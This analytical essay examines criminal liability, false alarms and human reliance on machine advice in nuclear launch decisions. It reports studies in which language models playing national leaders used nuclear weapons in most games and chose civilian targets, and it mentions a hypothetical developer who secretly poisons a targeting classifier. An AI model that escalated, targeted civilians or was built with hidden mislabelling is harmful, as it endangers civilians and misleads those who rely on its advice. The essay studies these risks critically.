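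| Adviser | Inducing the crime, or aiding it | The adviser persuaded the leader to commit it, or helped for the purpose of making it easier |
| Target planner | Committing the crime jointly, or aiding it | The planner knew what the aim point was and meant the plan to serve such an attack |
| Senior commander | Ordering the crime, or command responsibility | The commander passed on the order knowing why it was criminal, or failed to control subordinates who committed crimes |
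| Launch crew | Committing the crime | The crew knew whom or what they were firing at, or that the harm would be clearly excessive |
| Software developer | Aiding, by providing the means | The developer supplied the software for the purpose of making the crime easier |

A leader who orders a strike on civilians directs the attack, but Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg think it at least arguable that the crew who obey do not. For excessive attacks, they read "launching" as the act of the person who fires, such as the pilot or submarine commander, so the leader who gave the order does not launch the attack. Prosecutors could still charge the leader under Article 25, which covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, even if that other person is innocent. They would probably prefer this charge to ordering, which requires a completed or attempted crime, because a crew that knew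 nothing about the target may not have committed any crime.

A subordinate can also commit a crime through an innocent superior. If an intelligence chief knows that families are living in a tunnel but tells the president that it is a weapons store, and the president orders a strike on it, the president lacks criminal intent. The chief has that intent and has arguably used the president to carry out the crime. An adviser who honestly repeats a machine's error lacks that intent, and an adviser who argued against the strike has not aided it.

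*The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* defines planners as everyone involved in targeting before the final decision, including those who pick aim points, warhead yields and flight paths and those who assess proportionality. But a war plan that no one acts on is not a war crime, and the ICC can punish an attempt only after someone has taken a substantial step toward carrying out the plan. A planner who correctly recorded an area as empty is not guilty if a town has grown there by the time the president chooses the plan.

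Senior commanders may know more than planners because they can see fresh intelligence. If one of them learns that a target is no longer lawful, Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg say the commander must take appropriate steps, such as telling the original decision-maker in time. If the leader insists and the commander passes on the order, the commander has the knowledge required for a conviction. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell the president if an order was illegal. He added that officers who carry out an unlawful order can go to prison.

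Kgomosotho includes programmers among those who may be directly liable for crimes that involve autonomous weapons. Most programmers face little risk, because Article 25 of the Rome Statute requires an aider to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A developer who skips tests to meet a deadline has no such purpose. The risk would be much greater for a developer who secretly trained a classifier to label hospitals as launch sites.

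Customary law may set a lower bar for suppliers. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two executives of the firm Tesch & Stabenow to death for supplying Zyklon B to concentration camps, on the basis that they knew what the gas was for. Article 25 also sets a lower bar for people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, who need only know that the group intends to commit the crime. This could cover an engineer who keeps improving targeting software after learning that the leadership plans to use it against civilians.

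### When do superiors answer for their subordinates?

Command responsibility applies to superiors who did not order a crime but failed to prevent it or deal with it afterwards. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the superior must have had effective control over the people who committed the crime, and the crime must have resulted from a failure to exercise that control properly. The superior must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime, stop it or report it to the authorities.

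The required knowledge depends on whether the superior is military or civilian. A military commander is liable for crimes they knew or should have known about. A civilian is liable only if they knew about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. The crimes must also have concerned activities within the civilian's effective responsibility and control.

Suppose planners are deliberately placing aim points on housing, and a report about this goes unread before a strike. A general who should have read the report could be guilty, but a civilian minister who never saw it probably would not be. It is less clear which standard applies to presidents. Article 28 applies the stricter military standard to anyone "effectively acting as a military commander", which might cover a US president, who is commander-in-chief and personally authorises nuclear use.

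Customary law is slightly more lenient toward commanders than the ICC's "should have known" test. Under Additional Protocol I, the test is whether the superior had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a crime was happening or about to happen. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2001 that a commander does not commit a crime merely by failing to seek such information.

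According to RBC-Ukraine's *Hague court issues arrest warrants for Russian commanders of long-range aviation* (2024), the ICC alleged that Kobylash and Sokolov had ordered the strikes or committed the crimes jointly or through others. It alleged command responsibility only as an alternative. Prosecutors in a nuclear case would probably do the same. They would hardly need command responsibility if the president had ordered the strike. It would be more useful if officers had fired without permission or planners had hidden what they were targeting.

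The doctrine also requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If software misidentifies a shelter and everyone down to the crew honestly believes it, there is no subordinate's crime for the general to answer for. Kgomosotho adds that the software itself cannot be the subordinate, because commanders cannot teach it the law or discipline it. (Some scholars want to adapt the doctrine for AI.)

Commanders are difficult to convict even when their subordinates are human. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, for murders, rapes and looting by his troops in the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two. One error they found was that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced in commanding troops abroad from a distance.

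### The submarine commander

The commander of a nuclear-armed submarine who receives a valid order and a set of coordinates may not know what is there and cannot check. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg conclude that an officer who did not know and could not have known that the coordinates marked a civilian area did not intend to attack civilians. Such an officer would normally also not have known that the harm would be clearly excessive.

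Such an officer would therefore be unlikely to need to plead superior orders. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order excuses a crime only if the accused was legally obliged to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and if it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The plea matters for an officer who knew the facts but misjudged the law. If the officer knew that the coordinates marked a residential district with no military target, the order to fire would be manifestly unlawful on almost any view.

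A German court applied this idea to submariners in 1921. In 1918, the submarine U-86 had sunk the Canadian hospital ship *Llandovery Castle*, and its captain had then ordered an attack on the lifeboats. The captain fled, but the court convicted two of his lieutenants of helping with the attack, holding that everyone knew that killing defenceless people in lifeboats was illegal. Unlike a missile submarine's crew, the lieutenants could see whom they were attacking.

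Some courts have allowed no defence of superior orders. The Nuremberg tribunal's charter let judges treat orders only as a reason for a lighter sentence, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had the same rule. States still dispute which version is customary law. Under either version, an officer who lacked the required knowledge has committed no crime and so doesn't need the defence.

Officers also have duties that apply whether or not their conduct would amount to a crime. In *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg ask whether the officer has any information showing that the decision to attack the target is wrong. An officer with little or no information about the target has no basis for questioning the order and may rely on superiors. Whoever authorised the attack is then responsible. If a briefing makes it clear that civilian harm will be excessive,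 the officer should call off the mission. If it only raises a suspicion, the officer should postpone the attack and ask for more information.

The advice in *Implications of International Law for Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* assumes a rational leader who is trying to obey the law. If the supreme commander "is known to be unstable, irrational or reckless", or to have evil intent, the officer may no longer assume that an order is lawful. The officer must then verify that it is lawful and, if this is impossible, should decline to carry it out. The paper acknowledges that this would put the officer in a very difficult position and would probably breach military discipline.

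In practice, this duty to verify would often mean refusing the order, because the launch codes confirm only who sent it, and a submerged crew may have no safe way to ask why. It is also hard to judge when a leader "is known" to be unstable, especially for a crew that has spent two months at sea with little news.

In 1973, Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force decided that he did not need to know the answer to do his job, and eventually discharged him.

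An officer who ignored this advice and fired would not necessarily be a war criminal. Doubting the president's sanity or the software behind the target list is not the same as knowing that a particular target is civilian. A crew that had heard about errors in an AI system would have good reason to ask questions, but prosecutors would still need to prove what the crew knew about the actual target.

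### Who could try the case?

France and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states listed as parties in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel signed the statute in 2000 but never ratified it, and all three later told the UN that they did not intend to join. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it.

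The ICC can still try officials from these seven states for war crimes committed on the territory of a state party. Ukraine, Japan and South Korea are all parties, so the court could hear a case about a Russian strike on Ukraine or a North Korean strike on Seoul. It could also try a Belgian, German, Italian or Dutch pilot who dropped an American bomb, because those four states are parties. Turkey is not a party, so the court could not try a Turkish pilot on the basis of nationality. The UN Security Council can refer other cases, unless a permanent member vetoes the referral. The ICC's powers over aggression are much narrower, because without a referral it cannot try citizens of states outside the treaty.

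Fallout that drifted into the territory of a state party might also give the ICC jurisdiction. In 2019 its judges allowed an investigation into the expulsion of the Rohingya from Myanmar, which is not a party, because part of the crime took place in Bangladesh, which is. Nobody has tested whether this reasoning extends to radiation.

When France ratified the Rome Statute in 2000, it declared that the article on war crimes concerns only conventional weapons and can "neither regulate nor prohibit the possible use of nuclear weapons". New Zealand declared three months later that limiting the article to conventional weapons would be inconsistent with the principles of humanitarian law. New Zealand has the better argument. The definitions of the two most likely crimes do not mention any type of weapon, and Article 120 of the Statute forbids reservations, so judges could disregard a declaration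 that has the effect of one. Even if the French declaration were valid, it would not cover genocide or crimes against humanity.

The British statement is less direct. It refers the ICC to the United Kingdom's earlier position that the new rules in Additional Protocol I do not apply to nuclear weapons. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg think a British defendant might argue that the modern proportionality rule was new in 1977, so the crime based on it does not apply to nuclear weapons. This argument would not defeat a charge of attacking civilians, because that prohibition is much older.

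High office is no defence at the ICC. Article 27 of the Rome Statute applies to heads of state and removes any immunity that would otherwise block a trial. In March 2023 the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin, the sitting president of a nuclear-armed state, over the deportation of Ukrainian children. But the ICC has no police, and its warrants "rely entirely on being carried out by states", according to Amnesty International UK's *Ukraine new ICC arrest warrants against Russia targeting electricity infrastructure* (2024). Mongolia is a party to the statute but did not arrest Putin when he visited in September 2024.

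Other countries' courts must respect more immunities. The International Court of Justice held in 2002 that serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers are immune from criminal trial abroad, even for war crimes. States disagree about whether former leaders stay immune for their official acts. Lower-ranking officers have less protection. Germany's highest criminal court held in 2021 that a former Afghan army lieutenant had no immunity from a war crimes trial in Germany.

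A state could also try its own people. The French constitution gives presidents immunity for their official acts, except at the ICC. Britain made the Rome Statute's crimes part of its own law in 2001, but prosecutors in England and Wales need the consent of the Attorney General, a member of the government. The United States has had a War Crimes Act since 1996, but its Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have absolute immunity for exercising their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. Commanding the armed forces is an official act, so a federal prosecution of a former president for ordering a nuclear strike would probably fail. Generals, planners and launch crews do not have that immunity, but a president can pardon them.

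## How well do people judge machine advice when they have only minutes?

A president who launches because of a false warning may deserve blame even without having committed a crime. How much blame depends partly on how well anyone could have judged the warning in the time available. No leader is known to have faced a nuclear decision with advice from an AI system, so the evidence comes from false alarms by older machines, experiments on people who are not leaders, and simulations in which language models play the leaders.

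### The alarms people disbelieved

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Six minutes later, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles and leaders decided against retaliation. Test software had somehow got into the live display and shown a simulated attack, and NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls a distortion.

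At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. A faulty 46-cent chip was putting 2s at random into messages that normally reported zero missiles. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated. According to their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), every command post disbelieved the display within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts.

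One of these alarms nearly reached President Jimmy Carter. A military aide, William Odom, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski believed Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began in the middle of the night and one display showed 2,020 missiles.

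On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was false. He did not think the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later also described a "funny feeling" in his gut. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov had no power to launch a counterattack, though popular accounts, including one by Gizmodo, credit him with deciding not to. But if he had reported that the attack was real, his report would have gone to people who did have that power.

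In the last case, on 25 January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a rocket rising off Norway, on a path resembling that of an American submarine-launched missile. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase and conferred with his commanders for several minutes, until tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Analysts disagree about how seriously the Russians took the threat.

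Hart and Goldwater concluded that the American system worked in June 1980, because people judged the false data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. That is fair, but a few correct judgments don't prove that people are reliable. If officials had a one-in-five chance of believing each of these four alarms, they would still have dismissed all four about 41% of the time. None of the alarms came during a direct military confrontation. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officers might have launched bombers, or done worse, if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis.

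Procedures also continued after people had stopped believing the display. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to end the incident, and under the routine for such conferences, another airborne command post took off over the Pacific. Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

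AI software that fuses data could remove all three of the clues from June 1980. SAC's officers could compare NORAD's processed display with data straight from some of the sensors, but a fused display may show only the processed result. The random 2s produced an absurd attack, but a model trained to recognise attacks may make errors that look like real attacks. If every command post uses the same software, they will all see the same mistake. But software can also catch such faults. After the incidents, NORAD added programs that checked whether its outgoing messages matched the incoming data.

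### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

Petrov had good reason to be suspicious before he checked anything, because nuclear attacks are so rare. From January 1979 to June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, American officers held 147 conferences to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. They escalated to a "threat assessment" four times, because of a rocket body falling out of orbit, the simulated attack, a Soviet training launch with an odd projected path, and the bad chip. They had never held a "missile attack conference", the level that brings in the president.

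The falling rocket body looked like a submarine missile launched off Oregon, and Odom got a call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that he told Brzezinski it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Five years after the repairs of 1980, the GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that false events had not stopped.

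The earlier example of a warning classifier counted individual sensor signals. The same reasoning applies to the few alarms that get past every automatic check and reach a leader. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects an attack, and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm on a day without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

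Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm once in ten years, or on one day in 3,650. It is right on more than 99.9% of days. After an alarm, officers check a separate radar, which detects 95% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. These figures are invented.

| | Calm period | Tense period | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack that day | 1 in 365,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
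| Chance that an alarm is real | 1% | 27% | 78% |
| The same, if the radar confirms it | 48% | 97% | 99.7% |
| The same, if the radar sees nothing | 0.05% | 2% | 15% |

In the calm period, 99 alarms out of 100 are false, although the system hardly ever makes a mistake. Even an alarm that the radar confirms is about as likely to be false as real. In the severe crisis the same alarm is probably real, so a leader can't decide in advance to dismiss every alarm.

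The radar check changes the answer greatly, but only if the radar is independent. If one software fault affects both displays, the second row of the table still applies, even though the leader believes the third does.

Nobody can measure the chance of an attack on a particular day, so leaders have to estimate it from intelligence, which AI may also have processed. If a misread satellite image makes war seem more likely and then helps to trigger the alarm, leaders count the same evidence twice.

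Few people do this arithmetic well, even without time pressure. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. They asked how likely it was that someone who tested positive had the disease. The answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 gave it, and the most common answer was 95%. A briefer who tells a president that the system is "99% accurate" could lead the president to make the same mistake.

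### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. The *Vincennes* crew's mistake was closer to algorithm aversion, since their ship's system had tracked the Iranian airliner correctly.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. The experimenters asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person did ten real ones, with either ten or seven seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters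 described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could. After AI advice, the predicted rate was 19% for people least familiar with AI, rose to a peak of 29% with more familiarity, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only about two percentage points.

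These figures measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it led them into error, because half of it was correct. They also reveal little about the effect of time pressure. After AI advice, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined shorter deadlines with hidden features of the aircraft, and they always came last. Horowitz and Kahn treated it as established by earlier research that time limits increase reliance on machines, and did not test this separately.

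For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves.

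| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted share who switched when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second row is more useful for judging the danger, because people can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. By that measure, roughly one cadet in twelve gave up a correct answer because a machine contradicted it. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still being tested, while the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases.

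Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because only about half the advice was correct, so participants would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, so in many of the rounds counted as rejections they had probably already given the correct answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

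The cadets may have done better because of their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the comparison cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022, before chatbots were common, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

### Would a president do better or worse?

These results apply best to the officers who classify sensor data, whose job is somewhat similar, and much less well to a head of state. The participants looked at aircraft shapes for a few seconds, ten times, with nothing at stake. A president would have several minutes, would not see the raw data, and would be making the decision for the first time, with millions of lives depending on it. No known experiment of this kind has included serving heads of state, and the stakes could make a leader either more cautious about a machine or more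 desperate for a clear answer.

A president would also hear the machine's conclusion from people. Suppose an operator wrongly accepts a machine's classification, a general repeats it, and the president trusts the general. The president shows no automation bias in the usual sense, because they are trusting an experienced officer, but the machine's error still reaches them and now sounds like a human judgment. Even if several advisers agree, they may all be relying on the same machine output.

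Experience with other software could also mislead a leader. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A president who has received good target recommendations during months of conventional war may therefore be badly prepared for a nuclear warning system, whose alarms are mostly false. Officers who see many false alarms could instead become too quick to dismiss them. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

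### Language models in simulated crises

Unlike a warning system, a language model can interpret an enemy's behaviour, propose a response and argue for it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crisis games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

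At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of them, compared with 17% of the games without a deadline. Its median peak rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 450 marks the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 marks all-out war, while Claude's stayed at about 850. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games but won 75% of those with a deadline. Testing it only in open-ended crises would have made it look like a very restrained adviser.

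Under these deadlines, the models were told that the game would end after a certain number of turns, but they did not have to think faster, as people under time pressure do. The games therefore show how models react when told that defeat is near, not how they perform in a hurry. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a threatened regime or fear of a first strike, so the scenarios themselves may account for part of the difference.

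The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. A real leader who uses a nuclear weapon doesn't automatically gain ground, and has to deal with the deaths, the fallout and the reaction of allies. The high rate of nuclear use is therefore weak evidence about what the same models would recommend to a president. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced all three.

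One game does illustrate a danger of reading a model's advice quickly. At what it treated as its last chance to avoid defeat, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent accidents, and it turned these strikes into all-out nuclear war. A description like GPT-5.2's could reassure a leader with five minutes to decide, but it only states an intention and doesn't estimate how many civilians would die or how the enemy would respond.

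Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested models against the law of armed conflict. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for countries in 90 simulated crises, and Drinkall recorded whether they chose civilian targets. All three did, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average score for expected civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

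The differences between models suggest that a defence ministry's choice of model is legally important. But Drinkall tested older, general-purpose models that had not been adapted for military use, and did not claim to predict how specialised systems would behave. A targeting system could also block any target on a list of protected sites, even if the model proposed it.

Simulations between models leave out the person who receives the advice. They cannot show whether a president would follow a reckless recommendation, ignore it, or become more cautious after reading it. They also cannot show that humans would do better unless humans play the same game. In an earlier study that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. That comparison also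 lacked real stakes, because the experts knew that nobody would die.

### Does AI give leaders more time or less?

AI could give leaders more time to decide, because a missile's flight time is fixed and every minute that software saves on analysis is a minute the president can use. If officers need three minutes to assess a warning and software cuts that to one, a president who had six minutes now has eight. Two minutes could be enough for a second sensor to report. In the tense period in the table, that report would move the chance of a real attack from 27% to either 97% or 2%.

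The gain is limited, though, because software cannot make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner and does little to shorten the time crews need to launch. And the president benefits only if the state reserves the saved minutes for checking. Commanders might instead use them to prepare a faster launch or to present more options.

AI can also leave people less time to decide, because the enemy has it too. Kahn and colleagues report that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, which combines data to identify targets, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. An adversary that expects to face such a system has reason to fear for its mobile missiles and command posts. If it once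 had an hour to move a launcher after the enemy spotted it and now has ten minutes, faster analysis of its own can recover only a few of the 50 minutes it has lost.

Software that proposes targets faster also increases the number of decisions, which leaves the human less time to think about each one. An officer who reviews 20 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift has half an hour for each. If software proposes 600, the officer has one minute for each.

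In a surprise attack, AI could plausibly give a leader a little more time. In a conventional war that is getting out of control, the more likely route to nuclear use, it will probably leave less time, because both sides' operations speed up but people can't deliberate any faster. Both conclusions are inferences, since nobody has measured either effect in a nuclear crisis. A state would gain far more time by giving up launch on warning than by using any software.

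SAC dealt with its false alarms partly by slowing down. Before June 1980, its duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any indication of a missile attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. Modern software could make that comparison in seconds, but it would help only if the procedures still required someone to wait for the result.

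## Does lack of time excuse a wrong decision?

The law does not require a president with six minutes to check as much as planners with six months. Some legal duties become lighter when time is short, but others stay the same. States that keep the option of launching on warning have partly chosen how little time their leaders will have, so a court might have to decide whether a government can use that lack of time as an excuse.

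### What the rules concede to haste

Article 57 requires attackers to do what is "feasible" to verify their targets and to choose weapons that spare civilians. According to the ICRC (2021), this word shows most clearly how the article balances military against humanitarian concerns. When Britain ratified the treaty, it stated that a precaution is feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time (*Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 1998). Algeria's 1989 declaration, reproduced in the Verdragenbank database, also refers to the information and means available.

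Both definitions allow for a lack of time. *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* explains that attackers must obtain relevant information only if doing so is practicable. Suppose a satellite will photograph a target in 40 minutes, but the president has to decide in six. Nobody has to wait for the new picture, but someone must still look at the pictures already on file.

The duty to warn civilians before an attack is also flexible, because it applies only if circumstances permit. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg think a strategic nuclear attack will usually require a warning, since a warning is unlikely to undermine the attack. But a state that launches before incoming missiles land would have no time to give one.

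The bans on attacking civilians, on indiscriminate attacks and on excessive harm make no exception for haste. If planners know that fallout from a weapon will spread uncontrollably over several towns, the attack is unlawful however little time the president has to decide. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg add that feasibility does not limit the duty to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. That duty ends only when nobody can stop the missile.

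Lack of time can even count against an attacker. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg conclude that an attack cannot proceed if the reasonably available information does not show whether the target is lawful. A leader who has had no time to resolve a serious doubt must therefore not attack. They also call for "extreme" caution if the leadership has no continuous communication with the submarine or aircraft that will fire, because the leadership may be unable to withdraw the order.

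The British statements are more lenient about doubt. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. Britain applies this presumption only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and says that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. This statement concerns doubt about who is a civilian, and most residents of a city clearly are. It would therefore give little support to a government that tried to extend the reasoning from protecting troops to protecting a whole country under attack.

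### The reasonable commander

Judges assess many wartime decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information. In *Empathy at War*, Valentin Jeutner distinguishes this test from asking whether an act was reasonable, because this test requires judges to imagine themselves in the commander's position. That is harder for a nuclear launch than for an artillery strike, because judges can compare an artillery officer with thousands of others, but no leader has ever ordered a nuclear strike in response to a warning of attack.

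The best-known ruling on hindsight concerns the German general Lothar Rendulic. In late 1944, his army was retreating from Finland into northern Norway, and he feared that Soviet forces would pursue it. His troops drove out most inhabitants of the province of Finnmark and destroyed houses, bridges and ports. The Soviets did not follow as far as he had expected.

An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted Rendulic of this destruction in 1948, though it convicted him of other crimes. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces the tribunal's reasoning. The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction might well have been unnecessary. But they held that the situation had to be judged "as it appeared to the defendant at the time", and that Rendulic could honestly have thought the destruction necessary.

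Rendulic may not have believed that devastating the whole region was necessary. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) summarises research by historians and lawyers who re-examined the case and found that he considered only some destruction necessary. Josef Terboven, who governed occupied Norway for the Nazis, proposed the wider devastation, and Hitler ordered it on 28 October 1944. The prosecutors did not press Rendulic on his motives, and the judges largely believed him.

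The rule against hindsight still stands despite these doubts about the case. It would protect a president who relied on a warning that looked sound but later proved false. However, the tribunal asked whether Rendulic's belief was honest, and the modern test also requires the belief to be reasonable. According to the Lieber Institute summary, attackers who fail to check the available information act unreasonably. Criminal trials have separate rules on mistake of fact. Rendulic also had weeks to reconsider, so applying his case to a decision made in minutes is an extrapolation.

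In the same judgment, however, the tribunal did not excuse ignorance that commanders bring on themselves. It convicted Field Marshal Wilhelm List over the killing of thousands of civilians in reprisals in the Balkans. It held that a commander who receives inadequate reports must ask for better ones, and that if he doesn't, he cannot "plead his own dereliction as a defence". It also said that armies must follow the rules even if they lose "a battle or even a war" as a result.

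After a nuclear strike, judges may be tempted to ignore the rule against hindsight because so many people would have died. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, warns that courts and outside investigators increasingly assess attacks differently from the soldiers who carry them out. He notes that civilian deaths alone do not prove that an attack was indiscriminate or aimed at civilians.

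### Duress and necessity

Lack of time is not itself a defence under the Rome Statute. The closest defence is duress in Article 31, which also covers what many national laws call necessity. The accused must have acted because of a threat of imminent death or serious injury to themselves or someone else, whether from another person or from circumstances beyond the accused's control. The accused must also have acted necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, without intending to cause greater harm than they were trying to prevent.

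A president whose country is under nuclear attack faces such a threat. A strike on the enemy's cities would not stop missiles already in flight, but a strike on missiles the enemy has not yet fired might save lives. In the earlier example of the bunker under a city, the president would have an arguable plea if killing 250,000 civilians was the only way to save a million people. If the warning was false, there was no threat, so the president would also have to rely on a mistake of fact.

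The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a stricter view of duress. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped shoot hundreds of prisoners near Srebrenica in 1995 after his superiors threatened to kill him if he refused. In 1997 the appeals judges held, by three votes to two, that duress cannot fully excuse a soldier who kills innocent people, though it can reduce the sentence. The Rome Statute does not contain that restriction. A submarine officer who was forced at gunpoint to fire might therefore have a complete defence at the ICC but not in a court that followed the Erdemović ruling.

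### Iran Air 655

The closest real case occurred on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner left on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship fired two missiles about seven minutes after takeoff. According to the US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, Captain William Rogers had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire.

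Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending when the ship's automated combat system, Aegis, showed it climbing. They also reported an identification code that matched an Iranian F-14 fighter, although Aegis had recorded a civilian code. The inquiry thought an operator had probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. It concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack might have led the crew to distort the data without realising it.

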